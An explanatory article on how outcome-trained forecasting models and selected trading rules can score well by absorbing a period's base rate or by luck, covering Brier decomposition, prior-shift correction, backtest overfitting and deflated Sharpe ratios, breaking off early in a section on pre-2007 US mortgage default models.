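# Base rates mistaken for skill in models trained on past outcomes

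## How a period's outcome rates enter a model and its score

An outcome-trained model is a predictive model that its developers fit, select or reward according to what later happened, such as whether a borrower defaulted, a share price rose or a forecasting question resolved yes. The model learns the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs in a given population and period, from its training records. It may also learn signs that separate the cases where the outcome occurred from those where it did not, an ability statisticians call discrimination. Learning the base rate improves the model's scores as long as that rate holds, and a reader who sees only the scores can easily mistake this improvement for discrimination. When the rate changes, relying on the old one biases every forecast in the same direction.

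A clinic might want to predict whether each patient who arrives with a cough will test positive for flu. Its records cover the autumn, when 30% of tests were positive. A program fitted to those records is outcome-trained, and 30% is its base rate. The autumn weeks form a regime, a period in which outcome rates, and the links between signs and outcomes, stay roughly stable. When the epidemic arrives in January, 60% of tests come back positive, but the program's predictions are still based on the autumn rate.

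### Why training pulls a model towards the base rate

Developers mostly train and grade probability forecasts with two scores. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded 1 if it occurred and 0 if it did not; lower is better. Log loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to whatever happened. Now suppose a model ignores every sign and gives the same probability q to each case, in a period when the outcome occurs at rate p. Its expected Brier score is

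p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on q, so the score is lowest at q = p. Log loss is also lowest there, because the slope of −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q) is zero only where q equals p. Training that lowers either score therefore draws forecasts towards the outcome frequency of the training period, even if the data contain no useful signal.

Neural networks seem to learn this constant before anything else. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) proved this for deep linear networks with bias terms, simplified networks in which some constants contribute to the output whatever the input, in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*. They saw the same early phase in image-classifying networks, whose first responses reflected the distribution of the training labels regardless of the image. Human volunteers who practised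 a version of the task over three days also went through this phase.

A trained network can also revert to a constant prediction when its inputs are unfamiliar. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) tested networks on inputs that were less and less like the training data, across eight datasets of images and text. Predictions tended to move towards the best constant answer for the training set. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker internal signals, so the output depended mainly on the bias terms, whose combined effect was close to the training frequencies. There were exceptions, such as adversarial inputs (those designed to fool a network), and the experiments changed the inputs but not the rule that links input to outcome. If the pattern also holds for changes of regime, a network would rely more on the old period's rate as new cases became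 less familiar.

In logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, the base rate enters through the intercept. The model computes the log-odds of the outcome, ln(probability / (1 − probability)), as the intercept plus a weighted sum of the signs. With no signs, the fitted intercept is the log-odds of the base rate, which for the clinic's autumn is ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85. When the model includes signs, the intercept also depends on how the analyst codes them, but the fit still makes the average forecast over the training records equal the share of positives.

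Suppose fever is the only sign the clinic uses, and it is present in 70% of flu patients and 20% of the others. A logistic model fitted to the autumn data has an intercept of −1.83 and a weight of 2.23 on fever, which gives a patient with fever a 60% chance of flu and a patient without it a 14% chance. A model fitted to the January data has an intercept of −0.58 and the same weight on fever.

Logistic regression weights generally stay valid when the outcome rate changes. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) applies this result to the study of wars, using data on 303,814 pairs of countries by year, of which only 1,042 were at war. A researcher can save a great deal of work by collecting all the wars and a small sample of the peaceful pairs, but war is then far too common in the dataset. King and Zeng show that the weights on the signs remain sound in such a sample,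 and that subtracting one log-odds term corrects the intercept. The clinic's outcome rate shifts over time rather than through sampling, but the same algebra applies as long as flu patients continue to show the same signs.

### What a good score can be made of

Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, openly accepted that his score would reward forecasters for noticing that a period is wetter than normal, even if they couldn't say which days would be wet, and he considered this proper credit. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) uses an example of ten occasions, with rain on three. A forecaster who can't tell the occasions apart does best to give a probability of 0.3 every time, which scores 0.42 on Brier's original scale (0.21 on the modern scale, which is half as large). Relying on a long-run climate figure of 0.2 would give a worse score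 of 0.44, or 0.22 today.

Suppose 30% of questions resolve yes. A model that always outputs 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25, while one that has learned only to output 30% gets a better score of 0.21. If the yes rate then rises to 60%, the first model still scores 0.25, as it would at any rate, but the second scores 0.33. The second model does better only when the yes rate is below 40%.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy supplied the accounting that shows where these numbers come from, in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Group the forecasts by the probability they gave. Then

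Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability measures calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. It is the average squared gap between each group's forecast and the outcome's frequency in that group, so despite the name, a lower value is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's observed frequency and the overall frequency. It is large when the forecasts sort cases into groups with different outcome rates, and zero when a model gives every case the same number. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which depends only on the period.

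| Forecast | Yes rate | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 30% | 0.04 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Always 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Autumn fever model | 30% | 0 | 0.0485 | 0.21 | 0.1615 |
| Always 50% | 60% | 0.01 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Always 30% | 60% | 0.09 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Autumn fever model | 60% | 0.0533 | 0.0576 | 0.24 | 0.2357 |

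The constant 30% beats the constant 50% in the autumn entirely because of the reliability term, and its loss in January comes from that term too. The fever model has resolution in both periods, slightly more in January, but its score worsens from 0.16 to 0.24 because its January forecasts are far too low. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that a statistical adjustment can always, in principle, repair reliability after the fact but cannot create resolution. Making that adjustment requires knowing the new frequencies.

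Forecasters usually report a skill score instead of the raw score. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* defines skill as the gain in accuracy divided by the total gain available. For the Brier score, this is 1 − B/R, where B is the model's score and R is the score of a reference forecast. The result depends heavily on the choice of reference. The constant 30% forecast cannot tell any two patients apart, yet it has a seemingly respectable autumn skill of 0.16 against a reference that always outputs 50%. Its skill is zero against the base-rate forecast, which gives every case the base rate.

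A base-rate reference also needs a date. The autumn fever model has a skill of 0.23 against the autumn rate of 30%. In January, its skill against the current rate of 60% drops to 0.02. If an evaluator keeps the autumn rate as the reference, the January skill is 0.29, higher than in autumn, because the outdated reference has worsened more than the model has. Both January figures are correct, but only the 0.02 measures what the model adds once the clinic knows the current rate, so an evaluator who reports only the 0.29 hides how little that is.

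Pooling periods or places with different base rates causes a subtler problem that affects even measures people trust to isolate discrimination. In *Measuring forecast skill*, Hamill and Juras (2006) imagined a planet with two small islands where weather forecasting is impossible, so the best anyone can do is draw forecasts at random from each island's own climate. They simulated 40,000 days per island, with one island warmer than the other, and scored the forecasts for whether the temperature would exceed a fixed threshold. When the days were pooled, the random forecasts showed positive skill, which grew as the difference between the climates increased.

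It also grew in the ROC area, which is the chance that a randomly chosen yes case has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen no case. Guessing gives 0.5. For example, if the event occurs on 80% of days on one island and 20% on the other, and each island's forecast is always its own rate, the ROC area is 0.80 for the pooled data but 0.5 for either island alone.

The effect also appears in real forecasts. For winter rain and snow over the United States from 1979 to 2003, Hamill and Juras found a threat score (a common measure of hits against misses and false alarms) of about 0.415 when they pooled the whole country. When they scored areas of similar climate separately and averaged the results, it was about 0.28. They advise scoring within groups that share a base rate and checking that a forecast of pure climatology scores zero. The same effect occurs when base rates differ between years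 instead of places. If a test set covers both a boom and a slump, a model will score higher for distinguishing the two periods.

### When the rate moves and the signs hold

The clinic's January error can be repaired. Flu became more common, but fever was as likely as before both in patients with flu and in those without it. This is prior shift, in which the outcome's frequency changes but the signs that accompany it stay the same. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) lists label shift, target shift and global drift among its other names. If a new strain that seldom causes fever had arrived, the relation between sign and outcome would have changed, which is called concept drift.

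Papers define concept drift differently. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) counts any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, including prior shift. *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift* (2025) reserves the term for a change in the probability of the outcome given the inputs. Neither definition cleanly separates the clinic's two problems, because pure prior shift also changes the chance of flu given a fever, from 60% to 84%, while the chance of a fever given flu stays the same.

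Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, distinguish these changes by the direction of causation. When the outcome produces the signs, as a disease produces symptoms, the natural simple change is prior shift, in which the outcome becomes more or less common but still produces the same signs. If it begins to produce different signs, that is concept drift. When the inputs produce the outcome, the natural simple change is covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the risk attached to each input stays the same.

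A fall in measured performance doesn't show whether prior shift or some other change caused it. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) notes that accuracy, precision and the F1 score, the usual measures for yes-or-no classifiers, all depend on how common the outcome is. They change with the outcome rate even if the classifier stays the same, so drift detectors that monitor them can raise an alarm over prior shift alone. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) suggests a more direct check, which is to compare the signs within each outcome class before and after the change. If the signs among flu patients match last season's, and the signs among patients without flu do too, the change is prior shift. The check needs enough new cases with known outcomes in both classes, and these accumulate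 slowly when the outcome takes years to appear.

Where prior shift is the whole story, a short formula corrects the forecasts without any retraining. The standard derivation is that of Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*. Write π for the old rate and π′ for the new one. In the old period, Bayes' theorem gives

P_old(fever | flu) = P_old(flu | fever) × P_old(fever) / π

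and in the new period

P_new(fever | flu) = P_new(flu | fever) × P_new(fever) / π′

Prior shift means that the left-hand sides are equal. Setting the right-hand sides equal and rearranging,

P_new(flu | fever) = c × (π′/π) × P_old(flu | fever)

where c = P_old(fever)/P_new(fever). The same steps for patients without flu give the same c, with (1 − π′)/(1 − π) as the ratio of rates. Since the probabilities of flu and of no flu must add to one, c drops out. If r is the model's original forecast, the corrected forecast is

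(π′/π) r / [ (π′/π) r + ((1 − π′)/(1 − π)) (1 − r) ]

For the clinic, π′/π is 0.6/0.3 = 2 and (1 − π′)/(1 − π) is 0.4/0.7 = 0.571. A patient with fever had r = 0.6, so the corrected forecast is 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.229) = 0.84. The forecast for a patient without fever rises from 0.14 to 0.36. The correction multiplies every patient's odds by 3.5, and the logarithm of 3.5 is 1.25, which is the gap between the autumn and January intercepts. The corrected fever model scores 0.182 in January, for a skill of 0.24 against the January base rate. The correction does not change how the model ranks patients. Applied to the constant 30% forecast, the formula returns a constant 60%, which is well calibrated but does not distinguish one patient from another.

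Saerens and colleagues tested the correction on three medical datasets. They trained neural networks on equal numbers from each class, then tested them on data where one class made up only 20%. With the true rate supplied, accuracy rose from 67.4% to 78.3% on diabetes, from 68.0% to 79.1% on liver disorders, and from 91.3% to 92.6% on breast cancer. These tests favored the correction because the researchers created the shift by leaving cases out, which kept the signs within each class the same. Real changes in the rate may also change those signs. When the researchers estimated the new rate from cases without known outcomes, as hospitals may have to, they got most of the same benefit. On artificial data where the rate had not changed, adjusting to an estimated rate slightly lowered accuracy, from 87.0% to 86.9%. They therefore advise testing for a change before correcting for one.

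The formula fails when its assumption about the signs is false. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* warns that methods built for changed rates may break down when the distribution of signs within each class changes too. Suppose the January strain gives only 20% of its victims a fever, the same share as among patients without flu. Every patient's chance of flu is then 60%, with or without a fever. The corrected model uses the right overall rate but still treats fever as evidence of flu, so it gives 84% to patients with a fever and 36% to those without. It scores 0.298, which is better than the uncorrected model's 0.410 but worse than the 0.24 from giving every patient 60%.

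Applying the formula can also make correct forecasts wrong. Suppose the model uses a cause of flu, such as living with an infected person, instead of fever, and still forecasts 60% for exposed patients and 14% for the rest. If the exposed share of patients rises from 35% to about 68%, the overall flu rate climbs from 30% to 45%, but each patient's risk given their exposure stays the same, so the model needs no correction. An analyst who applies the formula because the overall rate rose will raise the exposed patients' forecast from 60% to 74%, counting the same change twice.

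### Leakage, luck and the outside view

A model can also do well on past cases for reasons unrelated to base rates. One is leakage, where information from after the forecast date reaches the model through its training data, its inputs or the choice of test cases. Researchers now study leakage in language models as a subject in its own right. Another reason is lucky selection. If a thousand coin-flipping rules each answer a hundred yes-or-no questions, the best of them will typically get about 66 right, and an analyst who reports only that rule will seem to have found one that can predict outcomes.

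Testing on new cases exposes both the lucky rule and the leaky model. The lucky rule drops back to about 50 right in its next hundred questions, and the leaky model loses its advantage as soon as its forecasts truly precede the outcomes. But the constant 30% forecast, which has only absorbed the base rate, keeps scoring about 0.21 on any number of new cases from the same regime, so the standard precaution of testing on unseen data confirms its score. To detect the problem before the rate changes, an evaluator has to compute the model's resolution or its skill against a base-rate forecast, either of which will be zero.

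A serious objection to treating any of this as a fault is that knowing base rates is a large part of good forecasting. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman urged planners to take the outside view, which means asking how often similar projects have succeeded before considering the details of their own. Philip Tetlock, who ran large forecasting tournaments, likewise says the best forecasters habitually start from the base rate. People often neglect base rates, so a model that never does has an advantage over many of them. On this view, the 0.04 difference in score between always forecasting 50% and always forecasting 30% reflects skill, and it is pedantic to deny that.

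A period's outcome rate is real knowledge, as Brier acknowledged in his remarks on the wet spell, and for some purposes it is all that anyone needs. A clinic manager deciding how many doses of an antiviral drug to order for next week needs the rate and has little use for a ranking of patients. A doctor with one dose left and two coughing patients needs the ranking. The constant 30% forecast can't help the doctor choose, however good its score, so it would be a mistake to credit the model with discrimination.

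A person taking the outside view has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases that resemble the present one, and can choose again if January's cases no longer resemble October's. A model trained on past outcomes skips this step because the dates of its training data set its reference class. Even a very large test may provide almost no evidence of how long that class will stay appropriate. Ten thousand patients from one autumn are enough to estimate that autumn's rate to within about one percentage point, but they cover only one autumn, so they show little about how often such rates change.

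## Trading rules selected on past prices

A trading rule turns past prices into positions, for example by holding a share whenever its average price over the last 5 days is above its average over the last 25. Researchers compare rules by backtesting them, which means applying each rule to past data as if the future were unknown and adding up the profits and losses. A rule chosen this way is a model trained on past outcomes, even if the researchers never fitted an equation, because they chose it for the returns that followed its signals.

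Most backtests report a Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. Analysts usually annualise it, so a rule that earned 8% a year more than Treasury bills, with a standard deviation of 16%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. Luck strongly affects the estimate. For a worthless rule, the annualised ratio measured over y years has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 1/√y, which is 0.45 for five years of data.

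### The best of many worthless rules

The last figure applies to one rule that the researcher chose in advance. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, worked out how good the best of N worthless rules will look. Suppose the rules are independent and their returns follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero. The expected value of the highest annualised Sharpe ratio is then approximately M(N)/√y, where

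M(N) = (1 − γ) Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))

Here Z⁻¹(x) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability x, e is 2.718, and γ is the Euler-Mascheroni constant, 0.577. By extreme value theory, the largest of many normal draws approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, whose mean is M(N).

With 100 rules, the two values of Z⁻¹ are 2.33 and 2.68, so M is 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68 = 2.53. For five years of data, dividing M by √5 gives an expected best Sharpe ratio of 1.13. A single worthless rule would do that well only about 0.6% of the time, so an investor who doesn't know about the other 99 rules will probably be impressed.

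| Worthless rules tried | Expected best, 1 year | Expected best, 5 years | Expected best, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 1.03 |

Bailey and colleagues also solve the formula for y, which gives a minimum backtest length. Someone who has tried 100 independent rules needs 6.4 years of data to bring the expected best down to 1. They consider this length necessary but not sufficient, and their main complaint is that researchers almost never report how many rules they tried. They compare the omission to an old swindle. A manager emails 10,240 people a forecast for next month's market, telling half that it will rise and half that it will fall. Each month he repeats this with only the people who received the correct forecast. After ten months, ten people have seen ten correct forecasts in a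 row.

Real trading rules are rarely independent, since many are small variations on one another. Bailey and colleagues simulated 1,000 daily prices as a random walk, so past prices could not help predict the next change. They then searched 8,800 monthly rules that differed in the day of entry, the holding period, the loss at which to sell, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a standard test that ignored the search gave a less than 1% chance that its true ratio was below zero. The formula predicts a ratio of about 1.27 for the best of 100 independent rules over four years, so the 8,800 overlapping rules were probably equivalent to far fewer independent ones.

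A worthless rule's later performance depends on whether its past returns affect later ones. When Bailey and colleagues simulated returns without this memory, the selected rules' Sharpe ratios were 1.2 to 2.6 in the selection period and scattered around zero afterwards. When they made returns tend back towards a long-run level, the better a rule had done in the selection period, the worse it did afterwards. They argue that crowded trades and bursting bubbles cause such reversals in real markets. If so, the usual warning that past performance is no guide to the future is too mild. The simulations don't show how often real markets behave this way.

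### Cross-validation and the probability of backtest overfitting

The obvious precaution is to choose a rule on part of the data and test it on the rest. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, object that a researcher who knows market history already knows roughly what the test years contain. The method also doesn't account for how many rules the researcher tried, and a different choice of years may give a different result. They propose combinatorially symmetric cross-validation, which uses every part of the sample for both selection and testing.

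1. Put the profits and losses of all N rules in a table, with one column per rule and one row per day.
2. Cut the rows into an even number S of equal blocks. Bailey and colleagues suggest 16 for most purposes, which makes each block a quarter of a year long in a four-year sample.
3. List every way of choosing half the blocks. With 16 blocks there are 12,870 ways.
4. For each choice, find the rule with the best Sharpe ratio in the chosen half, then rank that rule against all the others in the remaining half. Give the worst rule rank 1 and the best rank N.
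5. Divide the rank by N + 1 to get a number ω between 0 and 1, and compute ln(ω/(1 − ω)). This is negative when the selected rule falls below the median in the test half.

The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of choices with a negative result in step 5. It describes the selection procedure as a whole. Any performance measure can replace the Sharpe ratio. Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if the probability is above 5%, by analogy with ordinary significance tests.

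For the random walk with 8,800 monthly rules, cross-validation put the probability of overfitting at 55%. A second experiment added a real monthly effect by raising returns in the first five days of each month. The best rule then had a Sharpe ratio of 1.54, and the probability of overfitting fell to 13%, even though the two backtests looked about equally good.

Other tests included one good rule among 99 worthless ones over 1,000 days. The probability of overfitting was 70–80% when the good rule's Sharpe ratio was 1, and 10–20% when it was 2. Doubling the sample lowered these figures to 40–50% and 0–4%.

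In a test with no good rules, the figure was close to 100% because Bailey and colleagues had adjusted each rule's returns to average exactly zero over the whole sample, so any gain in one half was matched by a loss in the other. Without this adjustment, the best of many independent worthless rules in one half would rank above the median in the other about half the time, so a figure near 50% already means that the selection is no better than picking a rule at random. A high figure can also arise when all the rules are good and nearly equal, because their ranks then depend on noise. A low figure doesn't guarantee a profit, since a rule can stay above the median while all the rules lose money.

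*Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (Koshiyama and Firoozye, 2019) raises two further problems. Many splits select rules on later blocks and test them on earlier ones, so the method preserves time order only within blocks. The test halves also overlap heavily, so their results are correlated. Bailey and colleagues calculated a standard error of less than half a percentage point for 16 blocks, but their calculation treats the thousands of results as independent, although they all come from a single price history.

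### Lowering the Sharpe ratio for the number of trials

Cross-validation needs the daily results of every rule. A simpler approach is to reduce the winner's Sharpe ratio to account for the number of rules tried. Harvey and Liu (2015) propose this "haircut" in *Backtesting*, where they blame misleading Sharpe ratios on the finance profession's extensive search through limited historical data. The analyst multiplies the Sharpe ratio by the square root of the backtest's length to get a t-statistic, then uses it to find p, the probability that one worthless rule would give a result at least this extreme. If the researcher tried n independent rules and all were worthless, the chance that at least one would give such a result is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The reduced Sharpe ratio is the one that would give this larger probability in a single test.

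If the best of 100 rules has a Sharpe ratio of 1.13 over five years, its t-statistic is 2.53 and its p-value is 0.011. The chance that at least one of 100 worthless rules would do this well is 68%, so correcting for the number of rules tried reduces the ratio to 0.18. The same correction reduces a ratio of 2.0 only to about 1.5. A flat discount therefore cuts high ratios too much and low ones too little.

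A flat discount of a half is nevertheless common in the industry. In *How should you discount your backtest PnL?*, Rej, Seager and Bouchaud (2019) offer an explanation based on how researchers at investment firms behave. In their model, a researcher has found a rule with real value but must show an investment committee a minimum Sharpe ratio. If the backtest falls short, the researcher makes small changes until it passes, and each change fits noise and weakens the rule. For true Sharpe ratios of 0.3 to 0.5 and a minimum of about 0.7, the backtest overstates later performance by a factor of about two. The result assumes that no change ever helps, which Rej and colleagues admit may seem pessimistic.

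Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct for the number of trials and also for returns that don't follow a normal distribution. Their measure is

DSR = Z[ (SR − SR₀) √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃SR + ((γ₄ − 1)/4) SR²) ]

where SR is the winner's Sharpe ratio per period (per day, for daily data), T is the number of returns, γ₃ is their skewness and γ₄ their kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme returns are more common. Z is the cumulative standard normal distribution. The threshold SR₀ is √V × M(N), where V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the N trials. If the trials overlap, N should be the number of effectively independent ones, which analysts estimate by grouping rules with similar returns.

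Suppose the best of 100 independent rules has an annualised Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years, or 1,260 trading days. Its daily ratio is 0.0945. If the trials vary only as much as worthless rules would, √V is 1/√1,260 and the threshold is 0.0713 a day, or 1.13 annualised. With normal returns, the deflated Sharpe ratio is Z(0.82), or 0.79. Ignoring the other 99 trials and setting the threshold at zero would give more than 0.999. To reach 0.95, the best rule would need an annualised ratio of about 1.87.

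The 0.79 is one minus a p-value, calculated as if the rule's true Sharpe ratio were equal to the threshold. It is not the chance that the rule is good. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists confusing the two among five common errors, along with ignoring multiple tests. Calculating the chance that the rule is good would require an estimate of the base rate, which is the share of the rules researchers try that have any value.

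The correction depends on an accurate count of trials. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that read company news. The researchers logged every variant they evaluated and used the total to set the threshold. They made their selections on 2025 data and unsealed the returns for January to July 2026 only once. Their main signal's daily correlation with stock returns was 0.055 and 0.065 in two consecutive validation quarters, then fell to 0.020 in the sealed period. A looser search found trading conditions with Sharpe ratios of up to 6.8 on the two validation quarters, but these also failed. None of the preregistered strategies survived trading costs and the deflated Sharpe ratio.

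### How selected rules performed later

Measuring the effect of chance outside simulations requires trading rules that people actually chose and data that arrived later. *All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki et al., 2016) examined 888 algorithms that users had written on Quantopian, an online platform for designing and testing trading strategies. It compared each algorithm's backtest with at least six months of results from after its author had finished it. The backtest's Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. Volatility, the size of the largest loss and whether the algorithm hedged its positions were more informative. Users who had run more backtests also tended to see a larger gap between backtest and later results, as one would expect if repeated testing fits noise.

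The 2.5% is low partly because the follow-up was short. A Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4. If the algorithms' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, five-year backtests would explain only about 6% of the variation in six-month results, even with no overfitting and unchanged market conditions. The link between the number of backtests and the later shortfall is better evidence of overfitting, since noise in the follow-up would not produce it. Yin, Miki and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting*, attribute the Quantopian gap to regime change as well as overfitting, and a comparison of two periods can't show how much each contributed.

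Alpha Architect (2018), an investment research site, summarises a study of 215 strategies that global investment banks developed and promoted. The median drop in performance between the backtest and live use was 73%, more than the industry's 50% discount allows for.

David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff separated two causes of such declines in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016). They studied 97 company characteristics that academic papers had reported as predictors of stock returns. For each characteristic, they built a portfolio by buying shares with high predicted returns and selling those with low predicted returns. They then measured the portfolio's returns over three periods: the original paper's sample period, the time between the end of that sample and publication, and the years after publication.

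Returns were 26% lower in the middle period than in the original sample, and 58% lower after publication. A predictor that had earned 1% a month would have earned about 0.74% in the middle period and 0.42% after publication. Few traders could have known about the predictor in the middle period, so McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as an upper limit on statistical bias, which arises because researchers publish the predictors that happened to do well in their samples. The bias may be smaller than 26% because some traders may already have learned of the predictor from drafts. They attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to traders who read the research and reduced the profits by trading on it. As evidence, they found that the decline after publication was larger for predictors that had looked most profitable, and that returns fell less among shares that are risky or costly to trade.

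This decomposition does not account separately for changes in market conditions. If such a change reduced a predictor's returns before publication, the loss would count as statistical bias, and if it came later, the loss would count as the traders' response. The 97 samples ended in different years, so a single market shift would not affect all of them at the same stage. This limits the resulting error and makes the average more trustworthy than the same calculation for any one predictor. Researchers also disagree about how much of the literature is spurious. Dehkordi and colleagues cite studies in which many published predictors fail to replicate, and one by Jensen and colleagues (2023) in which most do replicate once the evidence is combined properly.

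### Rules that fit their period

A trading rule can do well in a backtest by chance, because the researcher tried many rules, or because it benefits from a real feature of the period, such as a long rise in share prices. The simplest example of the second case is a rule that holds shares every day. Like a base-rate forecast, it gives the same answer whatever the market data, and over a decade of rising prices it will beat most rules that move in and out of the market.

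Correcting for the number of trials does little to expose a rule that always holds shares. Suppose shares had an annualised Sharpe ratio of 1.4 over ten years, and this rule was the best of 100 tested. The expected highest Sharpe ratio among 100 worthless rules over ten years is 0.80. The rule's deflated Sharpe ratio is about 0.97, so it passes the usual test at 95%. The test is right that picking the best of 100 worthless rules would rarely produce such a record. But the calculation assumes that future returns will come from the same distribution as past ones, and the rule's profit depends entirely on that assumption. Comparing the rule with a portfolio that holds the market would show that it adds nothing, much as a base-rate reference gives the constant flu forecast a skill of zero.

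Cross-validation within the sample has the same weakness. For example, a researcher might compare four rules by total profit: always hold shares, hold them with half the money, stay in cash, and bet against shares. The researcher divides the sample into four blocks, in which shares returned 5%, 3%, 6% and 4%, then uses two blocks to select a rule and the other two to test it. There are six such splits. Because shares rose in every block, the rule that always holds them is the best in both halves of all six, and the probability of backtest overfitting is zero. If shares fall 20% in the following period, that rule does worst of the four.

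Suppose the 20% fall happened in the fourth block instead of after the sample. The half containing that block shows a loss, and the other half shows a gain. If the analyst selects on the losing half, the bet against shares ranks first, then comes last in the rising half. If the analyst selects on the rising half, the rule that always holds shares ranks first, then comes last in the losing half. All six splits fail, so the probability is 100%. With a 4% fall in the fourth block, two of the six splits fail, so the probability is 33%. Cross-validation can therefore expose a rule that depends on its period if the sample contains a change large enough to reverse the rankings, but it can't show whether noise or changing conditions caused the reversal.

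Bailey and colleagues warn that their method accounts for structural breaks only when these occur within the dataset, and that a strategy may be overfitted to one regime if the entire sample comes from it. Their checks of the method's accuracy could not have revealed this problem, because the simulated returns came from distributions that did not change.

Even when a sample contains two regimes, mixing the blocks weakens the test. Suppose eight of 16 blocks come from a rising market and eight from a falling one. Of the 12,870 ways to choose half the blocks, only two separate the regimes completely. In 87% of them, each half contains at least three blocks of each kind. Most splits therefore test whether a rule that did well in one mixture of conditions will do well in another. A trader who chooses a rule near the end of a long rise needs to know how it will perform when conditions differ from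 all those used to select it. Holding out whole periods tests this more directly, though only for changes that have happened before.

Generating more data from the same history doesn't remove the difficulty either. Sun and Lyuu (2022), in *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting*, propose testing rules on many artificial price paths, generated by a neural network that has learned the distribution of the historical prices. This helps expose rules that succeeded by luck, because a rule that merely fits the accidents of one path should fail on most others. In one of their demonstrations, the best rule on the first 400 days of a random walk had a Sharpe ratio of 1.62, which fell to about −1.02 over the next 400 days. In simulations where they knew the true process, the network's paths led to the same conclusion as paths from that process for 73% to 100% of rule settings,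 depending on the process and the strategy. But if prices rose throughout the training period, a network that learns their distribution well will generate more rising paths, and the rule that always holds shares will look even safer.

### The backtesting protocol

No calculation on the returns alone can settle whether a rule will keep working after the period it was selected on, so some researchers have turned to how people develop rules. Rob Arnott, Campbell Harvey and Harry Markowitz set out a protocol for developing them in *A Backtesting Protocol in the Era of Machine Learning* (2019). They illustrate the need for it with a strategy that buys and sells companies' shares according to a letter in their ticker symbols. The strategy does well in a backtest, but there is no conceivable reason for it to work.

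The protocol covers seven areas: the motivation for the research, multiple testing, the choice of data, cross-validation, changes in the model's environment, complexity and research culture. Several of its requirements are mainly meant to guard against lucky results. Researchers should record every rule and variable they try, including combinations they abandon, decide before they start which data to use and exclude, and prefer simple models. Managers should reward careful research whether or not it finds a profitable rule, because rewarding only profitable rules encourages researchers to keep searching until they find one.

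Requiring an economic reason before looking at the data can help with both problems. It rules out the ticker strategy, and it may reveal what a rule depends on. If the stated reason for a bond strategy is that interest rates have been falling, an investor knows to watch rates and can ask what happens when they stop falling. The reason has to come first because people readily invent one afterwards. Rej and colleagues remark that researchers usually have a plausible story for each change they make to a disappointing rule. A sound reason can still mislead about timing. The idea that shares reward investors for bearing risk is respectable economics, but it is compatible with a decade of losses.

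Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz advise researchers to expect structural change and to allow for other traders crowding into the same strategy. They also caution against repeatedly adjusting a live model, because this can overfit the live record just as earlier adjustments overfitted the backtest. In their view, historical data that researchers hold back are never truly unseen, because the researchers lived through those years and know when markets rose and fell, so only live trading provides a real test.

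That test is slow for most of the rules investors care about. Rej and colleagues calculate that it takes 43 years of data to distinguish a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 from noise with 99.9% confidence. The calculation assumes that the ratio stays constant throughout, so a trader who waits that long for proof also has to assume that the market has not changed.

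## US mortgage default models fitted before the housing crash

A mortgage lender can test a model sooner than a trader can, because within two years of making thousands of loans it knows which borrowers have stopped paying, but in the United States before 2007 that was still too slow. Lenders were making many subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with poor credit histories. They sold most of them for securitisation, in which a bank pools loans and sells investors the right to the repayments. Investors, rating agencies and banks judged these pools with statistical models fitted to earlier loans, and the models greatly underestimated defaults on loans from 2005 and 2006.

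### A model fitted to loans from 1997–2000

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, built a mortgage default model and tracked its errors year by year. They used a vendor's database that covered more than 90% of securitised subprime loans, and kept only loans for first-time home purchases, about 24,000 from 1997 and 794,000 from 2005. Lenders securitised about 30% of new subprime loans in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006.

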